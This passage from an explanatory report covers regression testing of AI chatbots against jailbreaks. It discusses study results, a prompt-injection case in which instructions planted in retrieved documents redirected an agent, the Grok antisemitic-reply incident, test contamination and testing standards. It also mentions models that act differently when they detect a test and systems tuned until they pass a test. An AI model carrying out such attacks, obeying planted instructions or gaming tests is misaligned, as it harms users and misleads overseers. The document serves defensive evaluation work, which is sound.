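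Liu and colleagues could not inspect OpenAI's training, so they looked for a similar trade-off in a model they could train themselves. After training on about 20,000 safety examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model refused 86% of PAIR requests, up from 17%, but its accuracy on the same sentence test fell from 84% to 52%. This shows that safety training alone can cause such damage, though it does not prove that OpenAI's model got worse for the same reason.

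Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested 17 attack methods on eight models, including three generations of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three popular human-written templates succeeded 13–20% of the time on Llama 2, at most 2% on Llama 3 and never on Llama 3.1. LAA, an automated search that starts from a template and tunes the prompt to each model, succeeded 88% of the time on both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 55% on Llama 3.1. Replaying only a stored list of the human-written templates would have made Llama 3 look almost perfectly safe, even though the strongest attack, LAA, worked as well as it had on Llama 2.

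Llama 3.1 also answered 39% of the same questions when Chu and colleagues asked them plainly. A well-known template seems to have become a signal to refuse. Many of the plain questions that models answered were on topics such as political campaigning, so the 39% is weak evidence about serious harm. The judging method that Chu and colleagues introduced, later called JailbreakRadar, flagged about 92% of answers in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. The high success rates that Chu and colleagues report may therefore be too high, but their zeros are easier to trust.

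Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models with a framework called PandaGuard and found that newer models were not consistently safer. Safety varied more among newer releases, and Qwen3 models could do worse than Qwen2.5. By contrast, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied 11 jailbreak methods to 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within the same family.

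The choice of models probably explains much of this disagreement. Huang and colleagues covered two families whose developers had invested in safety training for years, whereas Shen and colleagues included many providers with different priorities. The time between versions matters too, because success rates can fall over several generations even when an update released a few months after its predecessor raises them, as the April 2024 version of GPT-4 did. Some of the decline may also come from training on attacks that were already public.

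Studies disagree about whether larger models are safer. Shen and colleagues found that larger models of the same generation tended to be safer. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship, and among Llama models the larger ones were often less safe. Huang and colleagues observed that small models can look safer because they fail to follow a complicated jailbreak and so give the attacker a useless answer. A company that moves from a small model to a more capable one may therefore see new failures on old prompts that the small model could not follow. Those failures are real, even if the new model is better at recognising harmful requests.

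None of this gives a company much reason to skip a replay. A general trend towards safer models is weak evidence that a particular upgrade will make a product safer, because the product's safety also depends on its system prompt, documents and tools.

Zang, in *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, reports such a case from Promptfoo, which sells testing tools. After a customer moved an AI agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the agent's resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the input) fell from 94% to 71%. Zang attributes the drop to GPT-4.1 following instructions more literally, including those planted in the documents it retrieved. The customer added an output classifier, tightened restrictions on tool use and rewrote the system prompt for the new model.

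This is a vendor's account of one unnamed customer, and it doesn't give the number of tests. The percentages would fit a test of only 17 cases, with 16 passes before and 12 after. If four cases newly failed and none newly passed, the paired test described earlier gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0625, so the fall could be chance. The same fall across several hundred cases would almost certainly not be chance.

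The case also shows how a jailbreak corpus can miss a regression. If the stored prompts contain only user messages, a replay doesn't test how the system handles instructions hidden in retrieved documents. The support chatbot also searches company documents, so its corpus should include test documents with planted instructions, along with the harmless question that leads the chatbot to read them.

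### Editing the system prompt

Of the three changes, an edit to the system prompt gives the cleanest comparison. The model and guardrails stay the same, the company controls both versions of the prompt, and the engineer can alternate between them within the same hour. If the old prompt gives 12 violating answers and the new one gives 20, the edit and chance are almost the only possible explanations for the increase.

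Adding a harmless-looking instruction to a system prompt can affect answers it was never meant to affect. For example, "Always give the customer a direct answer" could weaken another instruction not to discuss other people's orders. A replay will catch this only if the corpus includes questions about other people's orders. Replaying only requests for weapons and malware would miss it, because the model may refuse those whatever the system prompt says.

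xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, described a serious failure of this kind in July 2025, after Grok's account on the social network X had praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic replies. According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the bot had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The underlying language model had not changed. Among other things, the instructions told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said that this led the bot to echo extremist views in users' posts.

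An ordinary jailbreak corpus would probably have missed the problem, because its prompts ask for something forbidden and its judge checks whether the model provides it. Grok's failures depended on the surrounding conversation. Its reply could take on the tone of a hateful post even if nobody had written a prompt to defeat a safeguard. A test that sent prompts straight to the language model would also have missed the problem, because the fault was in the code that assembled the instructions.

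A corpus built for that product could have caught the failures if it had included stored threads with extremist posts, a neutral request for the bot's opinion, and a rule that the reply must not endorse those posts. If 20 such threads each had a 20% chance of drawing a violating reply, a single replay would have had a 99% chance of exposing at least one violation. The actual rate is unknown, but the failures were frequent enough for users to notice them quickly.

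A company that retests only when someone edits the system prompt file would not run the replay after a change in upstream code. A better trigger is any change in the complete text that reaches the model. The chatbot can compute a hash of the assembled instructions, leaving out parts that vary by customer, such as a name or a date. If the hash changes and no replay is on record for the new hash, the release stops.

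Fixed prompts are also useful after such a failure. xAI found the responsible instructions by experimenting with different versions of them. A company can do this systematically by saving the conversations that went wrong and replaying them with every combination of the suspect lines kept or removed, since two instructions may cause a failure only in combination. Three suspect lines give eight combinations. Generating ten answers to each of 20 saved conversations under every combination would produce 1,600 answers and cost about $72 at the earlier price.

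Some apparent regressions after an edit are intended changes. If the company now allows its chatbot to promise refunds of up to $50, a stored constraint that forbids all refund promises will count correct answers as violations. The engineer should review the constraints before the replay, change those that no longer match the policy and rescore the baseline transcripts under the new constraints. An engineer who changes them only after seeing the failures could too easily explain away a real regression.

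A system prompt that worked with one model may also need changes for the next, as Promptfoo's customer found. The company therefore cannot treat a replay against the old model as evidence of how the same prompt will perform with a new one.

### Updating a guardrail

Many filters give each message a risk score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless messages. Retraining the filter can reduce both kinds of error, or reduce one and increase the other, so the engineer has to measure both.

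Because harmless messages far outnumber attacks, a small change in the filter's error rate can affect many customers. For example, the support chatbot might receive 100,000 messages a month, of which 200 are jailbreak attempts. If an update raises the share of jailbreaks that the filter stops from 80% to 85%, and the share of harmless messages that it blocks from 0.5% to 1.5%, the filter will stop 10 more attacks a month and block about 1,000 more harmless messages. That may be worthwhile if the attacks expose customer records, but not if they only make the chatbot swear.

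A small set of benign controls can't detect a change of this size. If the filter blocks none of 200 harmless messages, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of harmless messages blocked, or about 1,500 customers a month. If it blocks none of 3,000, the bound falls to 0.1%. The bound applies to ordinary customers in general if the company draws the messages at random from recent traffic, with personal details replaced. The jailbreak corpus doesn't support a similar claim about attackers. Checking 3,000 messages takes little compute because the filter can score them without the chatbot answering.

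Stored transcripts also let the engineer test new filters on jailbreaks without running the model again. The engineer can run the new input filter on the stored prompts and the new output filter on the stored answers, then compare their decisions with those of the old filters. Both versions process the same text, so the model's random variation can't explain any difference. This method fails for guardrails that rewrite a prompt or add a reminder to it, since the model might then answer differently. It also requires answers to the prompts that the old input filter blocked, which the company has only if it has run a replay with blocking switched off.

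Such a replay also shows whether stricter filters are masking a model that resists jailbreaks less well. Suppose the company wants to introduce the chatbot's new model together with stricter filters. These invented figures show the number of violating answers for each combination of model and filters.

| | Current filters | Stricter filters | Filters that only record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12 (3%) | 5 (1.25%) | 60 (15%) |
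| New model | 20 (5%) | 8 (2%) | 110 (27.5%) |

A company that compares only the product before and after the release sees violations fall from 12 to 8. The last column shows that, without filters, the new model gives almost twice as many violating answers as the old one. Customers are safer as long as the filters work. The weaker model is exposed if an attacker finds wording that the filters don't recognise, or if a colleague later loosens them because of complaints. The engineer needs only two replays to fill in the table, one for each model, with each filter recording what it would have blocked. The other columns can be worked out from those records.

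Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's automated tests, according to Zang. During a public demonstration in February 2025, someone still found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests, on the sixth or seventh day. The 86% rate suggests that the model offered little resistance to the kind of attacks tested without the classifiers.

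Shen and colleagues reported results with and without defences for this reason. The defences they tested typically reduced attack success by a third to a half, with larger gains for weaker models. The choice of model mattered more than the defence in their test. Without defences, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B failed more than 20% of the time, while Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o failed less than 3%. Halving the first group's rate would still leave it more than three times as high as the second group's undefended rate.

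The benefit also varied by type of harm. Even with defences, malware, fraud and breaches of privacy remained harder to prevent than other harms. Shen and colleagues suggest that these areas are difficult for models because harmless requests can closely resemble harmful ones, as when someone asks how an attack works in order to prevent it. For the support chatbot, a customer asking about their own order may use almost the same words as someone asking about another person's. A filter update that improves the total could leave the privacy results unchanged, or improve them by blocking genuine customers.

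A corpus can also exaggerate the benefit of an update if most of its prompts descend from a few templates. Chu and colleagues tested eight external defences and found that none stopped every attack. Yet even lightweight ones completely blocked prompts from LAA and similar methods, whose human-written templates leave recognisable patterns in the text. One new filter can therefore bring the attack success rate on such a corpus close to zero while remaining weak against unfamiliar wording. Counting results by template family would show how few distinct attacks account for the improvement.

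A guardrail can also change when nobody meant to update it. Zang reports that Google's Gemini models have safety filters with adjustable thresholds. By default, the filters block nothing on newer stable models, while on others they block content rated as medium risk or above. Switching between two Gemini models could therefore remove a filter without any change to the customer's code. A replay would show more violations, and the engineer might blame the new model. Setting the thresholds explicitly prevents this confusion.

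## Why scores on a known corpus improve without the system becoming safer

Jailbreaks that circulate online tend to stop working, and replaying them then makes the system look safer. In an early example, *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the PandaGuard team) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites since December 2022. They combined a sample of the prompts with questions that OpenAI's usage policy forbids and sent them to three versions of GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each version answered.

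| GPT-3.5 version | Plain questions | With jailbreaks from the 11 largest families | With jailbreaks from smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The November version resisted the jailbreaks far better but answered the questions asked without one as often as before. Adding a jailbreak now made an answer less likely, as in the negative Resilience Gaps that MLCommons later reported. Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as the result of 1 + 1, into the jailbreaks that no longer worked. The November version still refused, which suggests that it recognised the templates and refused them whatever they asked for. Either the model or a separate filter that OpenAI had not disclosed could have recognised them.

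Small automatic changes to the wording brought the average success rate back up to between 27% and 39%, still well below 68.5%, and usually took several tries per prompt. Either the update protected against more than exact copies, or the changes broke some of the jailbreaks. Testing the reworded prompts on the June version too would have helped to settle this.

Blocking known templates has some value. One of the most effective jailbreaks had been online for more than 240 days, and a block on it stops everyone who copies it. But a team that replayed only the jailbreaks would have reported an 85% fall in the attack success rate for a model that was just as willing to answer the forbidden questions. (Many of those questions asked for legal or financial advice or help with political lobbying, so the 41% says little about serious harm.)

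### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a later release of the support chatbot reduces violations from 20 to 4 of the 400 stored prompts. The chatbot may well be safer, but the model's provider may also have trained it on those prompts or close copies, the company's input filter may have learned their wording, or the developers may have adjusted the product until it passed this test. These causes can overlap, since training on a prompt can also teach a model its wording, but they would produce different results in further tests.

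| Explanation | Prompts on which results improve | Prompts on which they improve little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts or close copies entered the training data | Those that were available before training | Similar ones that nobody published |
| A filter learned their surface form | Those with the original wording | The same requests in other words |
| Developers tuned the product to the release test | Those the developers could read | Held-out prompts |
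| The system became safer | All of these | None, and benign controls still get useful answers |

A filter that has learned surface form may also block harmless requests in a familiar template, as in the 1 + 1 test.

These comparisons work only if the prompts on both sides are equally difficult. The surest way to ensure this is to write them together and divide them at random. For example, a company could write 200 prompts, let its developers read a random 100, and keep the rest private. If a later version improves much more on the 100 that developers read, exposure is the likely reason, because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Most published comparisons are harder to interpret because they compare old public prompts with new ones written by someone else.

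### Test prompts in the training data

Safety researchers often build training data from the same public collections that others use as tests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained models to refuse a jailbroken request in the same way as the plain one. It used 100 HarmBench requests for training, together with jailbroken versions from a public dataset, and tested on 100 different HarmBench requests in the same format. The test can therefore show whether the training carried over to other requests of that kind, but not whether it carried over to other kinds of jailbreak. If a company later replays all 400 HarmBench requests against such a model, 100 of them will be requests the model was trained on.

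Using different collections for training and testing gives a cleaner result. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also built its training data from HarmBench, but measured the attack success rate on two other sets, ClearHarm and the human-labelled jailbreaks in WildguardTest. It used two further sets to check whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

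Different collections can share prompts. According to *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), 45% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench come from older public sets. A single collection can also contain near-duplicates. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45% of the prompts in AdvBench, an older public set of 520 harmful requests, were nearly identical to at least one other. Under a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school maths problems. HarmBench had less duplication, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at the looser threshold.

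Near-duplicates weaken a test even if no prompt is in both the training and test sets. If a researcher trains on a random half of AdvBench and tests on the other half, a test prompt with one near-duplicate has a 50% chance of having it in the training half. At least 22% of the test prompts would have a near-duplicate in the training data.

Golchin and Wetter also found that public prompts rely heavily on openly incriminating words, which real attackers have good reason to avoid. When they reworded the requests without such words, the ten models they tested went from refusing most requests to answering most. A model can therefore score well on these collections partly by reacting to vocabulary. But rewording can also change what a request asks for, which may explain some of the increase in answers.

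Training on known jailbreaks is a legitimate way to make a model safer, because learning to refuse a working jailbreak removes a real weakness. The score on those jailbreaks misleads only when people treat it as an estimate of how the model handles others. Chang and colleagues' results on WildJailbreak and HarmBench showed how much collections can differ in this respect.

To infer what a provider trained on, a company can compare results on prompts published before the model's training cutoff with results on similar prompts published later. Prompts that the company wrote and never published are better, unless it sent them to the provider in earlier replays under terms that allow training.

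### Guardrails on public and new prompts

Young tested ten guardrail models for this effect, using about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, 1,445 in total. The most accurate guardrail overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts, which is within their 8.2-point margin of error.

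The overall figures are a poor measure of this effect because the two sets had different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through gets nearly all of those 500 right. The last two columns below show estimated results for harmful prompts alone. The estimates assume that each guardrail did as well on the 10 new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

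| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 49% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point drop almost disappears because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's drop gets slightly larger. Granite's steadiness is less impressive given that it caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

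Something other than the mix of prompts must explain Qwen3Guard's fall. It may have been trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote them to look like ordinary business or research questions, while many of the public ones are openly harmful. The correct label is also debatable in some cases. One example asks what protects against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), which many companies would want a chatbot to answer.

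Publication alone did not make prompts easy to detect. Taken together, the ten guardrails misclassified 9–28% of JailbreakBench prompts, depending on the category, but 57% of the jailbreaks collected from online communities, even though both sets were public.

Young also ran five of the guardrails with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm rather than just matching patterns. However, all seven runs used the same 1,445 prompts, so a guardrail that had memorised the public ones could have varied just as little. Young concedes that the study cannot prove contamination and mentions statistical methods that might detect it in later work.

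*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper fall, measured in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector from the security company ProtectAI scored 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, some of which may have resembled public attacks, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues call this evidence of memorisation.

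The evidence is weak. *Overflip* (2026) notes that ProtectAI's detectors look for prompt injection, but the 200 JailbreakBench prompts were plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. A detector of hidden instructions has little to find in a plain harmful question. Also, 45% of the harmful prompts came from older collections. A detector that had memorised public prompts might have caught some of those, but this one caught none.

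Even the detector's score of zero depends on the threshold for flagging a prompt. Neves and colleagues say they ranked the detectors by the best F1 each reached at any threshold. A zero is impossible by that measure, because flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667 on this set, which is evenly divided between harmful and harmless prompts. The zero must come from one fixed threshold. The detector scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one about 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. It was nearly useless for this task, but the study doesn't show that it had memorised anything.

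### Tuning until the test passes

The same study gives a clearer example of tuning. Neves and colleagues built more than ten versions of their detector, GuardNet, and compared many of them on the same 50 prompts. On those prompts, the final version had an F1 of 0.77 at the standard threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at a threshold of 0.65. On the 200 JailbreakBench prompts, the F1 was 0.714, not much higher than the 0.667 from flagging every prompt. Even the 0.714 used the threshold that worked best on those 200 prompts. Neves and colleagues warn against choosing a threshold on the final test set.

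Luck alone can produce gains of this kind. The chatbot with 40 unstable prompts from the discussion of release rules averages 12 violations per replay, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. If its developers try eight equally safe versions of the system prompt and keep the one with the fewest violations, that version will show about 8 violations on average, an apparent improvement of one third.

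A fresh replay would remove this gain, but gains from changes fitted to the stored prompts persist however often the corpus is replayed. If the developers add a rule that blocks a phrase found in five of the prompts, those five will stay blocked. Testing whether the rule blocks any other jailbreaks requires prompts that the developers could not read.

Suppose violations fall from 15 to 3 on the company's 300 open prompts and from 5 to 4 on its 100 held-out prompts after several rounds of changes. If the held-out prompts had improved in the same proportion, they would produce about 1 violation on average, and 4 or more only about 2% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably specific to the prompts the developers could read. This assumes the company chose the 100 at random. If it held out the hardest prompts, the developers could fairly argue that any real improvement would show up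 there last.

The company should also keep the results of every failed attempt, so that readers of the final score can see how many versions came before it.

### Rewording stored prompts

A company without held-out prompts can still reword the ones it has. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* to check developers' own safety claims. They identified 56 claims in the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about a model's behaviour. They could test only 29 of these with prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat.

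They then selected 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and matched them to the claims by hand. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had a matching request. A stored prompt can be on the same topic as a claim without testing it, so a corpus with prompts in every category may still leave many claims untested.

Each model refused more than 95% of the 97 requests. A program then made small edits to the requests, such as replacing a word, paraphrasing a sentence or naming a different group of people, and kept 1,836 variants. An automated panel of three judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but appeared to comply with a variant. Three researchers checked them all and confirmed only 19. In about half of the 312 cases, the edit had removed the harmful purpose of the request, and many of the other answers did not really comply.

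Automated judges marked about 9% of the roughly 3,400 relevant answers as failures. After human review, the figure was about 0.6%. A team that relied on the judges would have concluded that the refusals were brittle, when most of them held after the edits.

The 19 failures still affected 11 of the 167 refusals that Moshood and colleagues could test (6.6%). They contradicted 6 of the 9 claims that had a matching request and for which refusal was the right measure. There may have been more failures, since nobody checked the answers that the judges had not flagged. The edits were also mild, because the program discarded variants whose meaning seemed too far from the original.

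Moshood and colleagues' design could not show that the models had memorised the benchmark, and they do not claim that it did. They compared one answer to each original prompt with answers to about 20 variants on average. A model that complies at random 0.5% of the time, whatever the wording, has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts. When they sent the flagged variants four more times, about 80% of the answers again looked compliant, so many of these results were stable. But most of the flagged cases were not real failures, and they did not give the originals the same number of attempts.

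The support company can avoid this problem by trying the original and reworded prompts the same number of times on both versions of the chatbot. Suppose, for example, that the latest update appears to have fixed 16 stored prompts. The engineer sends each original ten times and also writes ten rewordings of it, and a colleague checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

| Violations | Before the update | After the update |
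|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 10 answers per prompt | 96 of 160 (60%) | 3 of 160 (2%) |
| 10 rewordings per prompt, 1 answer each | 80 of 160 (50%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |

The update removed almost every failure on the originals but only a fifth of those on the rewordings, so most of the apparent improvement depends on the exact text. The left-hand column is needed because rewording alone can weaken a jailbreak, as it did slightly here. If violations on the rewordings had fallen to 5, the company could be fairly confident that the update worked on more than the original wording. At the earlier price of about 4.5 cents per answer and verdict, the 640 answers would cost about $29. The engineer has to run this check before the provider retires the old model.

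### Known attacks still separate systems

Known attacks are still useful as tests because many systems fail them. FAR.AI's tests of July 2026 are the best recent evidence. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer assembled the other 500. The techniques were mostly known, but the researchers wrote new text for the prompts because they expected providers to have blocked widely shared wording.

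The researchers tested flagship models from four companies on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each attack on 8 requests per area. If an attack worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 other requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any area.

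| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Two models could be jailbroken for under $300, while two others withstood the attacks. The dollar figures are rough and assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. A second estimation method puts the cost at $102 to $581 in the areas where the weaker models failed, but the ranking stays the same. Plain requests would not have revealed the difference, because all the models refused almost every request in the chemical and explosives sets that came without a jailbreak.

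Random attacks also predicted well where expert attacks would succeed. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five areas. This supports using cheap, automated tests to find weak areas, though both kinds of attack used the same building blocks and might miss the same weaknesses.

The expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against the newer Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Replaying only the biology attacks would have given the false impression that the problem was fixed.

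None of the 1,000 attacks was a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a program drew the attacks at random from all valid combinations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks for each model. But there are more than 100 million valid combinations, so up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain.

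The judge may also have missed some jailbreaks. In a hand-labelled sample, it missed 23.6% of the real ones. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only about 69% and would not count as universal. The sample included 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none was a real jailbreak, so the judge's miss rate for those families is unknown. Like their successors, the earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in the main test, so the test cannot show whether the successors are safer.

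Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Such attacks can change the result completely. In work from October 2025, attackers who adapted to each of 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

A confirmed failure needs fewer qualifications than a pass. If an attack reliably produces harmful answers and a person has checked them, the system is vulnerable to it, regardless of how the testers chose their prompts or what the developers trained on. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards relies on this asymmetry. It requires that no known or easily found version of the listed techniques can reliably get dangerous help from a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that meeting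 the standard does not certify a model as secure, but failing it means attackers can break the model with techniques that competing products already withstand. Such a failure is more serious when the attacks are old, because the developer has had time to prepare for them.

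## Laws, standards and certificates that ask for evidence of testing

Several laws, standards and certificates call for AI companies to provide evidence of testing, though no law requires them to meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. A Chinese standard sets pass marks on banks of questions, and replaying a fixed corpus can meet almost all of that requirement. Security standards and certificates tend to require adversarial testing after each change or at set intervals, and a replay provides part of the evidence for this. The European Union's code for the most capable models also calls for an open-ended search for failures, which a fixed corpus cannot provide by itself.

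### Question banks with pass marks in China

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public, mainly those whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 types of risk, ranging from inciting subversion of the state to gender discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and answers too unreliable to help the user. The assessment method draws random samples from each of three question banks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English in 2026.

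| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Short accounts of the standard often give only two of these rules: acceptable answers to 90% of 1,000 questions and refusal of 95% of 300. The figures are correct, but the 1,000 and 300 questions are minimum samples from larger banks. These accounts also omit the automated check and the third bank, which provides benign controls.

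The standard doesn't supply test questions. Its requirements apply to the service provider, so a company that assesses itself writes both the test banks and the criteria for judging the answers. As a result, two companies' scores aren't comparable, and each company has a reason to write easy questions. A regulator or outside evaluator could follow the same method with different questions. The standard also suggests collecting questions that make the model fail, using them to improve the model, and testing again after each update. Its rules for the three test banks don't tell companies to exclude those questions, so a company could tune its model on the same questions it uses to test it.

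The rules set quotas for the question banks by type of risk, and the questions must cover every language and medium the service supports. The rules don't require any jailbreaks, so a company could meet them with plain questions.

An output filter cannot help a model reach the 90% mark, because the standard applies that mark to the model's output before any other processing. In the invented figures for the support chatbot, 12 of 400 jailbreaks got through on the old model with the current filters, and 60 got through without them. If those 400 prompts were the question bank, the model would score 85% and fail, even though only 3% of the jailbreaks produced a violating answer in the finished product.

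A stored list suits this standard, but the company has to update all three banks at least once a month. The standard doesn't say how many questions to replace, so the company can keep a stable core for comparison and add a few new questions at each update. Random sampling makes releases harder to compare, because two samples of 1,000 from the same bank of 2,000 have only about 500 questions in common, and a paired comparison would lose half its data. The company can avoid this by sending all 2,000 questions every time and having people check a random 1,000 of the answers. Checking these and 600 answers from the two refusal banks takes about 27 hours at one minute per answer.

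The pass mark is poor at detecting regressions. If an update raised the share of harmful answers from 1% to 8%, the model would still pass. The overall score can also hide failure on a whole type of harm. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions for each of the 17 risks listed under "socialist core values" and discrimination, but only 20 for each of the other 14. A bank of 2,000 could therefore contain 20 questions on privacy, 20 on personal information and 20 on trade secrets. A model that failed all 60 would still score about 97% if it answered the rest safely. These subjects may be the most important ones for a support chatbot, but the refusal bank need not cover them at all.

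Companies must also reassess a model after an important update, and an assessor checks for a record of each reassessment. This clause concerns the model, so it does not clearly require a new test after an edit to the system prompt or a guardrail.

It is uncertain how strictly the standard is enforced. The T in GB/T means it is recommended, not mandatory. The 90% threshold is in the main text, but the bank sizes and the refusal thresholds are in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

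### Test suites that run after every change

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, comes closest to prescribing a jailbreak regression suite. Its AI Security Verification Standard is a checklist for people who build or review AI systems. One item in the chapter *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* requires reviewers to verify that a suite of red-team prompts, jailbreaks and checks for forbidden content is under version control and runs on every model update or release. This item is at level 1, the most basic of three. At level 2, an automated judge must also measure the rate of harmful content and flag any regression beyond a set threshold.

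Replaying a frozen corpus satisfies both items. But the company chooses the prompts and the threshold, so a suite of 30 outdated jailbreaks could pass the review. A level 3 item covers whether the evaluation allows for models that behave differently when they detect a test. This particularly matters for a corpus of famous jailbreaks, which models can learn to recognise.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and does not set a pass mark or specify a list of prompts. It calls for test processes that are objective, repeatable or scalable, and for organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools. A replay with a hashed corpus and stored transcripts fits this description well. The framework also calls for measurements under conditions similar to actual use, which favours replaying the corpus against the whole chatbot and not just the bare model.

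The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. It also tells them to confirm that the application's controls are independently audited at least once every 12 months, with further assessments after significant changes. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, for companies that develop models, tells auditors to check whether technical audits such as red teaming follow a formal process. A replay by the company's own engineers can document how they tested a change, but it does not count as independent testing.

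### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that NIST's framework has no direct certification path. Companies whose customers want a certificate can turn to AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Accredited auditors check the applicant's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

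AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements. An applicant has to run its own tests across its risk categories, document the results and obtain a sign-off before it deploys a change that needs formal approval. Changes that should need approval include a new model, a material edit to the system prompt, and the addition or removal of a guardrail. Replaying a jailbreak corpus before and after each change meets much of this requirement, but the applicant would need other tests for risks that the corpus leaves out, such as invented facts.

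Under B001, the control on adversarial robustness, applicants should adopt a classification of attacks, such as NIST's, and carry out comprehensive adversarial testing at least quarterly. The control's examples of testing include red teaming, jailbreak attempts, prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. Applicants should also keep secure records of the test cases and results, and give each problem an owner and a deadline. A replay covers the jailbreak attempts and produces good records, but on its own it would be weak evidence of comprehensive testing.

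Five further requirements call for outside experts to test the product at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside the product's purpose, hallucinations (invented facts), unsafe tool calls, and other high-risk answers the applicant has identified.

None of these requirements sets a number of prompts or a pass mark, or calls for new attacks. For harmful answers, the standard even suggests ToxiGen, a published benchmark of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. An outside tester who sent the same prompts every quarter could therefore argue that the tests met the requirements as written.

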